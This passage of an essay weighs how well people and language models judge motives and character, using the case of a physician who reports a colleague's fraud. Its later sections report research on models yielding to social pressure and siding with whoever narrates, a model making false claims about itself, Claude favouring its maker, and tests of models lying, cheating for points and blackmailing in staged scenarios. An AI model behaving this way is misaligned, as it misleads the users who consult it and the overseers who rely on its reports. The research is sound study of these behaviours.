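It is harder to say whether she also knows which of them is spiteful. Bauer should have the advantage because spite is difficult to observe, but its being undesirable should favour her friend. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, take the model to mean that other people judge evaluative traits better only if they can also observe them. If so, the friend may be the better judge of whether Bauer is vindictive, since vindictiveness shows in how she treats people over the years, while Bauer may be the better judge of what she wanted on the day she sent the report. But Vazire measured no moral traits, and there is no test for spite comparable to an IQ test for intelligence.

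### What the studies count as the truth

Without such a test, researchers often check whether people agree. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014) had 173 students and local residents rate themselves on 41 statements about traits such as fairness, honesty, compassion and self-restraint. Then 493 friends, relatives and colleagues nominated by the participants rated them on the same statements. People's ratings of their own moral character correlated at 0.36 with an acquaintance's ratings. By the calculation used earlier for envy, about 62 of every 100 people who rate themselves above the median would also get an above-median rating from an acquaintance. Agreement was highest for self-restraint (0.42) and lowest for compassion (0.15).

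Helzer and colleagues took this as evidence that moral character exists and that people can see it. The acquaintances probably did know more about a person than she had told them. An acquaintance's ratings correlated with the person's own at about 0.36, so if acquaintances had simply believed what people said about themselves, the correlation between two acquaintances of the same person would have been about 0.36 × 0.36, or 0.13. It was actually 0.24. But it was only 0.08 among the students' acquaintances, and across the whole sample two acquaintances hardly agreed about how honest someone was (0.09).

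Even if Bauer and her friend agreed, both could be wrong. In *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, Bollich (2016) compared people's reports about themselves, and their peers' reports about them, with recordings of what they did. For several days, 216 students wore small audio recorders, and research assistants listened for moral behaviour such as expressing gratitude or sympathy. The students' reports of how often they did these things agreed moderately well with reports from up to five peers, but neither matched the recordings well. The recordings are an imperfect standard too, because they miss silent kindness and whatever happens while the recorder is off. People judge more neutral behaviour better. In an earlier study with recorders, *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl found that people and those close to them were about equally accurate overall. People were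 better judges of how much they argued, for example, while those close to them were better judges of how often they went to class.

Other results are mixed. Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) found almost no correlation between how moral people thought they were in general and how moral their acquaintances thought they were. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports moderately high agreement about honesty and proneness to guilt among pairs who knew each other well, even though people tended to assume the other person was like themselves. According to the Max Planck Institute's summary, *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), a panel of 17 psychologists agreed that self-knowledge in one area does not imply self-knowledge in another. So Bauer might be right about how anxious she is but wrong about her grudges.

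All these studies are about traits or habits, but Lees, Young and Waytz (2022), in *Morally questionable actors' meta-perceptions are accurate but overly positive*, asked about the motives for particular acts. They collected 135 accounts from people who had done "something bad for a good reason", such as stealing food while homeless or inventing references for a job application. The first group of writers rated how far selflessness, compassion, loyalty, self-interest, anger and a wish to avoid conflict had motivated them, and guessed what ratings the average person would give. Later writers answered a longer list of questions. In all, 933 people then read the accounts and gave their own ratings.

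The writers were fairly good at predicting how readers would see them, but they expected a more favourable view than they got and thought their motives were more obvious than they were. Bauer may therefore be surprised that her friend has to ask. However, Lees and colleagues treated the motives the writers reported as their true ones. When a reader saw more self-interest than the writer admitted to, they counted this as the reader's error, though the reader may have been right. The study can therefore show how well people know their reputations, but not whether they know their motives better than strangers do.

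If Bauer wants a second opinion, she should choose carefully whom to ask. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that people tend to choose informants who think well of them, and they describe the ideal informant as someone who knows you well but does not particularly like you. Such people are hard to find because most of us spend little time with people we don't like. Dr Schmitt comes close to fitting this description, but he is unlikely to be impartial.

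### Butler's two tests

Joseph Butler thought an enemy could be useful even if not impartial. The tenth of his *Fifteen Sermons*, "Upon Self-Deceit", is about the biblical story of King David, who slept with Bathsheba and then arranged for her husband to die in battle. The prophet Nathan told David about a rich man who had many sheep but took a poor man's only lamb. David was furious and said the man deserved to die, and Nathan replied, "Thou art the man."

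David already knew that it is wrong to take what belongs to someone else. When Nathan told him about a man who had stolen a lamb, he applied the rule at once, and too harshly. Butler thinks people are so partial to themselves that they judge their own conduct differently from everyone else's, or avoid looking at it. He compares them to someone who has squandered his fortune and never opens his accounts because he knows roughly what is in them. He thinks this self-deception is easiest where duty has no exact limits. If Bauer had falsified a bill, she could hardly persuade herself that she hadn't, but she could more easily deceive herself about resentment, because nobody can say exactly how much is too much.

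The first of his two remedies is to imagine that someone else did what you did, and judge that person. Suppose Bauer hears that a man once humiliated a physician at another hospital, and that the physician has now reported him. Bauer would probably think that the report was right and that the humiliation may have influenced it. Unless she knows of some relevant difference, she should think the same about her own report. Michael Moore's test works in the opposite direction, by having judges imagine their own guilt if they were in the culprit's place.

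This corrects a double standard, but it gives Bauer no new information. If she remembers the quarrel as a minor disagreement, she will imagine the other physician's quarrel as minor too, and find no fault with either of them.

Butler's second remedy is to ask which part of your character an enemy would attack. Schmitt might say that Bauer had been waiting for an excuse, that she never spoke to him before going to the compliance department, and that she had ignored worse conduct from people she liked. He would probably call her spiteful whether or not she was, so his accusation is almost no evidence that she is. But he has a strong motive to look for facts that Bauer would rather overlook, and she can check the ones he mentions. If she did ignore worse conduct from people she liked, that is evidence about her motives no matter who points it out.

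### Batson's escape experiments

Butler's tests require Bauer to judge what she did as she would judge someone else. She can also check her motives by considering what she would have done in a different situation. Daniel Batson, who later ran the coin experiments, had used this method in the laboratory to study why people help someone they feel sorry for. They may want to end that person's suffering, or only to stop feeling upset by the sight of it. Both motives lead to helping, so the help does not show which one they had. But someone who only wants to stop feeling upset can also do so by walking away.

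Batson and his colleagues (1981) had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine apparently receive painful electric shocks. She was really an actress on videotape. The experimenter then gave each student the chance to take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. Half of the students knew that if they refused, they could leave, and the other half knew that they would have to go on watching. The researchers also told some students that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which they expected to increase empathy, and told the others that she was very different. The number who volunteered to take the shocks was as follows:

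| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Elaine seemed similar | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Students who thought Elaine was different from them mostly helped only when they would otherwise have had to watch her suffer, as one would expect if they wanted to spare themselves. Students who thought she was like them helped just as often when they could leave, which suggests that they wanted her suffering to stop.

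Critics replied that a student who leaves the room will still remember the person in need, so she may help because she expects to feel guilty or sad afterwards if she doesn't, which would also be self-interested. Batson and colleagues (1988) tested the guilt explanation by giving some participants a good excuse for refusing to help, and those who felt strong empathy mostly helped anyway. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) told some participants that they would soon forget the person in need, and empathy still led them to help. These results make the self-interested explanations less plausible, but each experiment can rule out only a motive that somebody has thought of.

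We also learn more about groups than about individuals from this method. Seven students took Elaine's place when the alternative was to keep watching, but no student was in both situations, so nobody knows which of the seven would have left if they could. Bauer reported Schmitt once, in one situation, and she needs to know whether she would have acted differently in another.

### Three questions for Dr Bauer

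To copy Batson, Bauer has to imagine situations in which duty and rival motives would have led her to do different things. She could imagine that the false bills came from a friend. If she would have reported the friend, her sense of duty was enough to overcome her loyalty, so she did not need a grudge to report Schmitt. If she would not have, loyalty may be the reason, so she should also imagine that the bills came from the colleague she neither likes nor dislikes. If she would not have reported that colleague either, she probably needed the grudge, unless something else made Schmitt's case more serious.

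Bauer can also ask whether she would have reported Schmitt anonymously. If so, she did not need the credit, but she has not ruled out spite, because a spiteful physician might prefer an anonymous report, which is safer. She may also underestimate how suspicious a public good deed looks to others. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) had some people predict how others would judge their own public good deeds, and had a second group judge similar deeds by someone else. In two experiments, the first group expected to seem more principled than the second group thought the other person was.

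If she would not have reported him anonymously, she may have wanted the credit, wanted Schmitt to know who had brought him down, or believed that people should know who is accusing them. She could try to tell the first two motives apart by imagining that everyone except Schmitt would learn her name, and then that only Schmitt would.

Finally, she can ask whether she would have reported him if she had nothing to gain, for example if someone else was certain to get his post. If so, she did not need the prospect of his job to act. This does not rule out spite either, because Hume's vengeful man gives up his own comfort to hurt an enemy. If she would have kept quiet, duty may still have played a part. Reporting a colleague is risky, and she may have needed both a sense of duty and some hope of advancement to do it.

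So only the question about who the culprit is tests for spite, and it can miss spite that she did not need. A fourth case may help. Suppose the insurer was about to correct the bills, recover the money and stop the fraud without punishing anyone, so a report would achieve nothing except to get Schmitt into trouble. The table shows what Bauer would do if she had only one motive and it was strong enough to make her act:

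| Imagined case | Duty to stop fraud | Spite | Wish for credit | Wish for his job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit is someone she neither likes nor dislikes, with an equally good job | Reports | Does not report | Reports | Reports |
| Nobody will know who reported him | Reports | Usually reports | Does not report | Reports |
| Someone else will get his job | Reports | Reports | Reports | Does not report |
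| The fraud will stop anyway | Does not report | Reports | May report | Reports |

If duty and spite were each enough to make Bauer report, she would report in the first three cases and might conclude that she had acted from duty alone. In the fourth, she would still want to report Schmitt, although there was no fraud left to stop. That would not quite prove spite, because she might think fraud deserves punishment. She could check by asking whether she would also report the colleague she neither likes nor dislikes if the fraud were about to stop anyway. But if her spite was too weak to make her act on its own, she could pass all these tests even though spite was one of her motives.

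### She still has to guess

Batson could watch what his students did, but Bauer has to predict what she would have done, and people are too optimistic when they predict their own good deeds. When Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students before a charity sale whether they would buy a daffodil, 83 per cent expected to buy at least one, but only 43 per cent did. At most, then, just over half of the students who expected to buy one were right. If physicians are as optimistic about reporting fraud, "I would have reported anyone" is true no more often than that. Bauer may also find it easy to explain why she would have reported anyone, but people in the choice-blindness experiments found it easy to defend opinions that they had not expressed.

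The same students were more realistic about others, and expected 56 per cent of their fellow students to buy a daffodil. Bauer might therefore do better to first ask how many physicians would report a colleague they were indifferent to. If she thinks about a third would, she needs some reason to believe she is one of them. Her past conduct could provide one, for example if she once reported false bills from a colleague she hardly knew. Her friend may remember such cases too, and this may be the friend's most useful contribution.

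She could also look for a new case. If she checks the records of the two friends she suspects and finds the same fraud, she will see what she does instead of having to imagine it. But the new case is an imperfect test of her earlier motives, because she now knows that she is testing herself and might report her friends to prove that she had not been spiteful towards Schmitt. That would be a poor reason to report anyone, and close to the self-indulgence that Bernard Williams described.

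### Should she be looking at herself at all?

Some philosophers think that a person who is deciding what to do should not ask about her motives. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who has orders to drop bombs on an enemy town and asks whether he may do so. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend. He needs to know what the bombs would do and whether anything justifies it. Thomson was writing about intentions, but the argument seems to apply at least as well to motives. If Bauer had asked her friend beforehand whether she should report Schmitt, the friend should have asked about the bills.

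T. M. Scanlon developed this view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argues that a moral principle can be used in deliberation, to identify which facts count for and against an act, and in criticism, to judge how the agent made her decision. An agent's motive usually matters only for criticism. Bauer can decide whether to send the report, but she cannot simply decide to be moved by duty. If it were wrong to report Schmitt out of spite, and she could find no other motive in herself, she would have to let the fraud continue because she disliked him, which would be a strange reason to give the people who pay for the insurance.

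Some cases seem to go the other way. An employer who turns down an applicant because of the applicant's race does wrong, even if he could permissibly have turned down the same person for lack of experience. Scanlon accepts that an agent's reasons matter in some such cases, partly because of what they express about the person who suffers, but he thinks these cases need special explanations. Defenders of the traditional view that intentions can in themselves make an act wrong find this less convincing. The two sides need not disagree about an accurate report of a real fraud, though, because someone can think Bauer's spite was bad without thinking she should have kept quiet.

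This is a good reason not to spend the evening before the report examining one's motives. But Bauer has already sent the report, and her friend is asking what that shows about her character. On Scanlon's account, blaming someone means judging that her attitudes have damaged her relationship with others and changing one's own attitude to her accordingly. Schmitt might admit that Bauer was entitled to report him and still refuse to have lunch with her if he learns that she did it to see him suffer. Her friend might become more careful about what she tells Bauer.

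Bauer may also have to give evidence against Schmitt or say whether he should keep his job. *Self-Knowledge and the Development of Virtue* (2017) warns, much as Williams did, against acting for the sake of one's own goodness. But it also argues that a person can control her tendencies better if she knows what they are and what provokes them, and that this knowledge can be useful even if it is fallible. If Bauer knows that humiliation makes her want revenge, she can leave the decision about Schmitt's punishment to someone he has never insulted.

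A grudge can matter even before an agent acts, because it may have affected what she believes. Thomson's pilot needs to know what the bombs will hit, and if he has reason to think that hatred has distorted his reading of the map, he should check it again. Bauer can ask someone who has never met Schmitt to review the bills without seeing his name. She does not have to find out first whether she is spiteful, because the precaution takes little effort even if she is not.

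## Do language models judge people's motives and character consistently?

Dr Bauer's friend could also ask a language model such as ChatGPT, which has nothing to gain by clearing Bauer. Researchers have given models many kinds of moral questions, but few seem to have asked them whether a particular act shows bad character. Some studies had models rate motives or character traits. Others recorded whom a model blamed for a conflict, which of two people it ranked as morally better, or what it advised someone to do.

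These results only partly carry over to the friend's question, because blaming Bauer for a quarrel is not the same as calling her vindictive. A model's answers may be inconsistent with people's answers, or with its own answers to the same question worded differently. The first kind of inconsistency isn't necessarily a fault in the model, since people could be wrong.

### Kinder motives than people see

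The human ratings in Wu and Dreher's whistleblower study came from Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues (2026). Depending on the version of the story, Bauer either keeps quiet about the false bills or reports them to the compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper. Each person read one version and rated Bauer's motives and character from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher gave the same material to five models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b.

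The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when Bauer reported the fraud, in any of the three ways, than when she kept quiet. The human figures come from 125 people.

| Rating | Change among people | Change in the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wanted to do her duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
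| Wanted to benefit herself | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm or humiliate others | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both judged that a physician who reports fraud has a better character than one who keeps quiet. People also suspected her of more hostility, but the models mostly did not, and every model attributed to her a stronger wish to help.

Reporting the fraud did not make people think Bauer more helpful, perhaps because the statements mentioned only helping, supporting or assisting "others". A physician who keeps quiet may be trying to help Schmitt, and some people may have given the silent Bauer credit for that. Only about 30 people read each version, so the true change could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. Even the top of that range is below the smallest increase in any model.

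Among people in the study who read the same version and gave the same ratings for Bauer's other motives, each additional point for the wish to harm went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower. Someone who gave that wish the highest rating would therefore rate her character only about 0.7 points below someone who gave it the lowest. The connection was weaker still in four of the five models. Part of the reason may be that the models' ratings clustered at the ends of the scale, since ratings that hardly vary cannot show much of a connection. The models gave the maximum for all three statements about duty in 45 to 71 per cent of their answers, depending on the model.

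### Malice only when the story gives a reason

In a follow-up study two months later, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) put the motive questions to four newer models in October 2026: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated her wish to help higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points depending on the model and on whom she told. They rated her wish to harm lower, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. Their ratings for duty were higher than people's when she went to the newspaper and close to people's otherwise.

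A model might register hostile motives internally but leave them out of its answers, perhaps because its developers trained it to be polite. To test this, Wu and Shi examined a small model, Google's Gemma 4 12B. They wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, each in four versions that gave the person a different motive. They used these texts to train a linear probe for each motive, a simple statistical detector that reads the model's internal activity. They then compared the probe's reading just before the model gave a rating with the rating itself. On their scale, 1 matches texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state an opposite one.

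When Bauer told the compliance department, the probe reading for the wish to harm was 0.10 and Gemma's rating was −0.02, a difference well within chance. For the wish to help, the reading was 0.05 and the rating was 0.79. For duty, the reading was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18. So the probe does not seem to reveal a low opinion of Bauer that is missing from Gemma's ratings, and the ratings for good motives are higher than the probe readings. However, a probe detects only one pattern of activity, and a model may hold information about a motive in some other form.

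Asking respondents to rate malice suggests it to them, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Brotzeller and colleagues had also asked 201 people to explain in their own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues who misled customers, or had kept quiet about them. Depending on what he did, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1 per cent of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, that share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. When they instead added an equally long sentence about moving an armchair, it was 7 per cent or less.

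Bauer and Schmitt have quarrelled, but the published scenarios do not mention a grudge. A model like Gemma will hardly ever suggest spite unless the friend mentions the quarrel, and then it may do so most of the time. A quarrel is a good reason to consider spite, but nobody asked people about the version with the grudge, so it is unclear whether Gemma gave it too much weight. Part of the increase may come from having Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to", which invites a single motive. When Gemma rated Bauer's motives one by one, a sentence about resentment raised its rating of the wish to harm by only about 0.2 on a scale of the same kind.

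None of this shows whether people or models judge motives more accurately, because Bauer is fictional and has no real motives. To find out, someone would have to measure how many real whistleblowers act partly from spite. If very few do, the models' charitable view is more accurate than people's suspicion.

### The same conflict in other words

Most people who ask a model about their conduct tell it a longer story, and they can tell the same story in many ways. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) tested how much the way a story is told affects whom models blame. It used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) had to blame the narrator, the other party,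 both or neither, or ask for more information.

The researchers then had another model rewrite the posts without changing the conflict. After trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, 7.5 per cent of the verdicts changed. That is about the rate expected by chance, since the models' verdicts varied even on unaltered posts. Over three attempts, 4 to 13 per cent of posts received more than one verdict, depending on the model.

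Changes to the narrator's point of view altered 24.3 per cent of the verdicts, averaged over two kinds of rewriting. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 per cent. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's vocabulary changed 21.3 per cent. In this second kind, the narrator asks "Am I at fault?" instead of asking whether she is an asshole. If Bauer exaggerated the sums once, she was at fault, but "asshole" sounds more like a verdict on her as a person. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore have been reasonable answers to a different question.

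The whistleblower study seems to show the opposite. The models' ratings of duty were almost the same whether the respondent had learned of the events as they happened or heard about them later. But the respondent was a bystander in both versions. When someone retells a forum post in the third person, the person asking for a verdict is no longer the person being judged, and after such changes the models more often blamed both parties or neither.

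Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions by asking for the verdict first, asking for the explanation first, or moving the instructions into a separate message that sets up the conversation. Verdicts agreed across the three arrangements only 67.6 per cent of the time. Agreement on ordinary posts is probably higher, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases with each of four verdicts for this test. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party alone, and those were the most stable. Models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts.

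The largest difference came from giving no instructions. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in 9.2 per cent when they received only the story and replied freely. In these free replies, they often offered sympathy and practical advice and left the question of blame open. If Bauer just types out her story, she is much less likely to read that she was at fault than if she makes the model choose a verdict.

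### When the narrator admits a habit

Some of the sentences that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added were relevant to the verdict. In one set of posts, the narrator admitted that she had reacted this way before. The admission does not change the act, but it adds evidence about her character, since a repeated act points to character more than a single one does, as the participants in Forsyth and Pope's study assumed. It therefore gives someone judging her character a good reason to change the verdict, but gives little reason to someone judging only the act.

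The admission changed 12.1 per cent of the verdicts, about five percentage points more than trivial edits did, and on balance moved them towards blaming the narrator. So the habit apparently had only a small effect on the models' verdicts. Even that effect may not reflect a judgement of character, because someone who knows that she tends to overreact has more reason to be careful, so the admission may make the act itself look worse. And where a verdict already put all the blame on the narrator, the admission could not make it harsher.

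When the narrator added that most people she had talked to thought she was in the wrong, verdicts moved towards blaming her by 4.3 percentage points, more than after any other addition of this kind. In a judgement of character, what she says about her own habit should count for more than these people's opinion, unless they know her well, because she has seen the habit and they may know only about this one conflict.

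The models were slightly more likely, by 1.9 points, to put all the blame on narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong. But that insistence, like Bauer's denial to her friend, should hardly affect the judgment in either direction.

### Two acts by one person

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, came closer to testing how models judge a whole person. They described pairs of people by one past act each and asked ten models which person was morally better. They used the answers to rate each of 229 acts with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by whom they beat. They then described people by two acts each and rated 160 of these people in the same way. The models, which date from 2025 and 2026, were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5-Flash.

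The sum of a person's two act ratings accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the ratings of people, but extreme acts counted for more than their own ratings implied. Some people had done something heroic, such as running into a burning building to save a stranger, and also something slightly wrong. Others had done two small kindnesses. The sums for the two groups were almost equal on average (2,119 and 2,120), yet all ten models rated the first group higher, by an average of 35 points. This effect is small, since under the Elo formula a lead of 35 points means winning about 55 per cent of comparisons.

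A rare act can deserve great weight, as it would if Bauer sent her file to every hospital within a hundred miles, but the ratings of single acts should already reflect this because they also came from asking which person was better. Zhang and colleagues put five comparisons of this kind to 25 people, who chose the same person as the models 62 per cent of the time, which is not reliably more than half. Like the models, people do not simply add up acts, since they tend to give bad ones more weight than good ones.

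A person can also be morally better than most and still have a particular vice. The woman who ran into the burning building may pursue grudges against her colleagues, and a ranking of people from better to worse would not reveal this vice.

The models agreed with one another more than with the human participants. Even where their ratings of people departed from the sums, they did so in similar ways (average correlation 0.57). If the friend asks three models about Bauer and gets the same answer each time, she learns less than she would from three people who reached that answer independently.

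### Experts, majorities and the person asking

Bauer's friend may also tell the model what other people think. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models on 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four versions of Llama, a Mistral model and two Qwen3 models, and most date from 2024. The researchers asked each question once without comment and again with a remark that experts, or most people, favoured a certain answer, without giving any argument for it.

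Models gave up an answer that the answer key marked right 37.1 per cent of the time when the remark favoured the wrong one, and gave up an answer marked wrong 36.8 per cent of the time when the remark favoured the right one. On factual questions, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, at 40.2 per cent against 31.8 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models yield to moral pressure whether or not it improves their answers.

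The equal figures may show only that the models could not tell which answers the key counted as right. Before any pressure, their moral answers matched the key only 50.3 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If someone had written the key by tossing a coin, a model could not distinguish "helpful" remarks from "misleading" ones, since both would simply claim that its answer was unpopular. Even a very discerning model would then yield equally often to both.

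The study is better evidence of how easily models yield. GPT-4o yielded in about one case in seven, and GPT-4o-mini in nearly two out of three. Asking the models to reason first raised the average to about 51 per cent in both directions. Telling them to judge independently lowered it to about 17 per cent, but also made them less likely to accept a correction. The remarks cited experts and majorities, so they were closer to a friend telling the model that everyone on the ward attributes Bauer's report to spite than to a user arguing back.

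Language models sometimes side with whoever is telling the story. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) presented conflicts from the same forum from opposing points of view, and the models affirmed both sides in nearly half of them. If this happened with Bauer and Schmitt, she would read that she had done her duty, and he would read that she had treated him badly. A human listener who hears only one side may also be won over, but a careful one would make her answer depend on whether the story is complete.

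### A preference for "no" and for doing nothing

Models may also favour certain answers whatever the question is about. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found two such biases in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, models now at least two years old. The researchers measured advice about what to do, not judgments of blame or character. In 13 moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than 285 Americans did, a tendency called omission bias. The models also tended to answer "no", even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant the opposite action. People did not show this second bias. Both biases reappeared in everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum.

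The omission bias is hard to reconcile with the whistleblower ratings. Some of the dilemmas were about whether to expose wrongdoing, and a model with this bias would tend to advise Bauer to keep quiet. Yet the models in Wu and Dreher's study generally rated her character lower if she kept quiet. Both studies tested GPT-4o, but neither asked it for both advice and a character rating in the same case.

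Cheung and her colleagues did not test whether the preference for "no" extends to questions about motives. If it does, a model that answers "no" to the friend's question, "Was the report spiteful?", may have judged that the report was not spiteful or may only be favouring the word "no". The friend can check by also asking whether the report was free of spite. If the model answers "no" again, it has contradicted itself, and she has learned nothing about Bauer.

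Both biases seem to come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Cheung and her colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found the biases in the chatbot but not in the version without this training. The lack of malice in Gemma's readings may not come from chatbot training, because Wu and Shi found that internal readings for the wish to harm were no higher in a version of Gemma without it. However, that version's ratings varied too little for a proper comparison.

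### Which of these would be faults in a person?

Language models share some human failings. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before unrelated questions about other people's conduct. After unpleasant passages, three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B) became more likely to call the conduct wrong, in Qwen's case by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, showed no reliable change. Psychologists have reported similar effects of disgust and noise on people, although critics question some of those experiments.

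*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports a double standard in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models read about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. When estimating which was the doctor, they took into account how common men and women are in each job, as Bayes' rule requires. But they condemned a person who had drawn the same conclusion in the same way. People do this too, though to a lesser extent. Butler's first test is meant to expose this kind of double standard.

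Other inconsistencies are less clearly faults. Whether a changed verdict is a mistake depends on what caused the change:

| Cause | Example | Would it be a fault in a human judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A different verdict on an identical story | Yes, if she presents a close call as certain |
| Wording | Answering "no" to a question and to its opposite | Yes |
| Mood | Harsher verdicts after reading about a foul smell | Yes |
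| Double standard | Condemning an inference that one makes oneself | Yes, unless she can name a relevant difference |
| Sympathy with the narrator | Siding with both parties in turn | Yes, if she forgets that she has heard only one side |
| Other people's opinions | Yielding to an expert or a majority | Only if they know no more than she does |
| New evidence | Suspecting spite after learning of a grudge | No, unless she gives it too much weight |
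| Starting assumptions | Seeing little malice in whistleblowers | Only if whistleblowers are more spiteful than she assumes |
| Way of combining acts | Giving extra weight to a heroic deed | Unclear, since people disagree about such cases |

People might do no better on some of these tests. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the models only with themselves, so we don't know how many human verdicts would have changed when the same stories appeared in the third person. But when Cheung and her colleagues reworded the dilemmas in their study, people's answers changed less than the models' did.

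Newer models may also be steadier, since the studies of wording and pressure mostly used models released before mid-2025. The friend can check how steady her model is by telling the story again from Schmitt's side and comparing the answers. This would not reveal an assumption that affects both answers, such as that people who report fraud seldom mean harm.

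## Are language models right about their own motives and character?

Suppose the friend asks a language model about Dr Bauer, then asks whether the model itself tells people what they want to hear. It answers that it tries to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome. Bauer might say the same about herself, and the friend could compare that answer with how Bauer has behaved in the years they have known each other. To check the model's answer, the friend would have to see what it does.

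Language models learn to write by predicting huge amounts of text, and in much of it people explain why they did things. A model can therefore give a fluent account of its motives whether or not the account is true. Models sometimes say plainly false things about themselves. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a version of Claude that ran a vending business and told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers have no agreed way to measure a model's inner states, so they check what it says about itself against its behaviour.

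A language model's motives are easier to investigate than Bauer's in one respect. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation a hundred times, then change one detail and do it again, while Bauer can only guess what she would have done in another case. But the same behaviour can still have more than one explanation. A model that drops a correct answer when a user objects may tend to agree with users, or it may have been unsure of the answer from the start.

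### What can "motive" mean for a model?

Researchers can look for what moved a model to act by testing what its behaviour depends on, without deciding whether it feels or wants anything. Qureshi (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Owain Evans and his team, who asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned perhaps investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. One might call this loyalty to Anthropic, meaning only that the estimate depends on which company the user mentions. Bauer's colleague test works the same way.

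Researchers can also look for internal activity that produces the behaviour, and check whether the behaviour changes when they strengthen or weaken that activity. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, distinguish the network that generates the text from the Assistant, the character whose lines the network produces. They think it may be a mistake to say that the network has goals, but that it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, just as we can ask what a character in a novel wants.

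A claim about a model's motives can be true in one of these senses and false in another. The Assistant might sincerely want to be impartial, in the sense that a character can be sincere, while its estimates still favour Anthropic. Most studies of self-report avoid this problem by asking models what they would do, not why.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-knowledge by measuring how models behaved in nine tests and comparing the results with the models' own predictions. The behaviors tested included giving in to pressure, lying, cheating for points, discrimination, breaking an airline's booking rules, and blackmail in staged scenarios. The study covered six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It ran each leading model with and without step-by-step reasoning,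 for twelve entries in total.

Using exam questions in 57 subjects, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user insisted that a different one was right. They then asked the model how often it would do this. Llama 3.3 70B replied that it never would, in any subject, so its answers did not show in which subjects it was most likely to give in.

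They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour, and 0 means that they are no help. They counted a constant answer like Llama's as 0. To see whether ignorance of the test was the problem, they gave the models more and more information:

| What the predictor received | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
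|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28 when a different model read the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

When the models had only a description, their answers about themselves predicted almost nothing about their behaviour. Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking a model about "you" still added little or nothing. A model's answers about itself scored +0.24, and its answers to a general question that did not mention the model scored +0.28, a difference well within chance.

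### Why the general question matters

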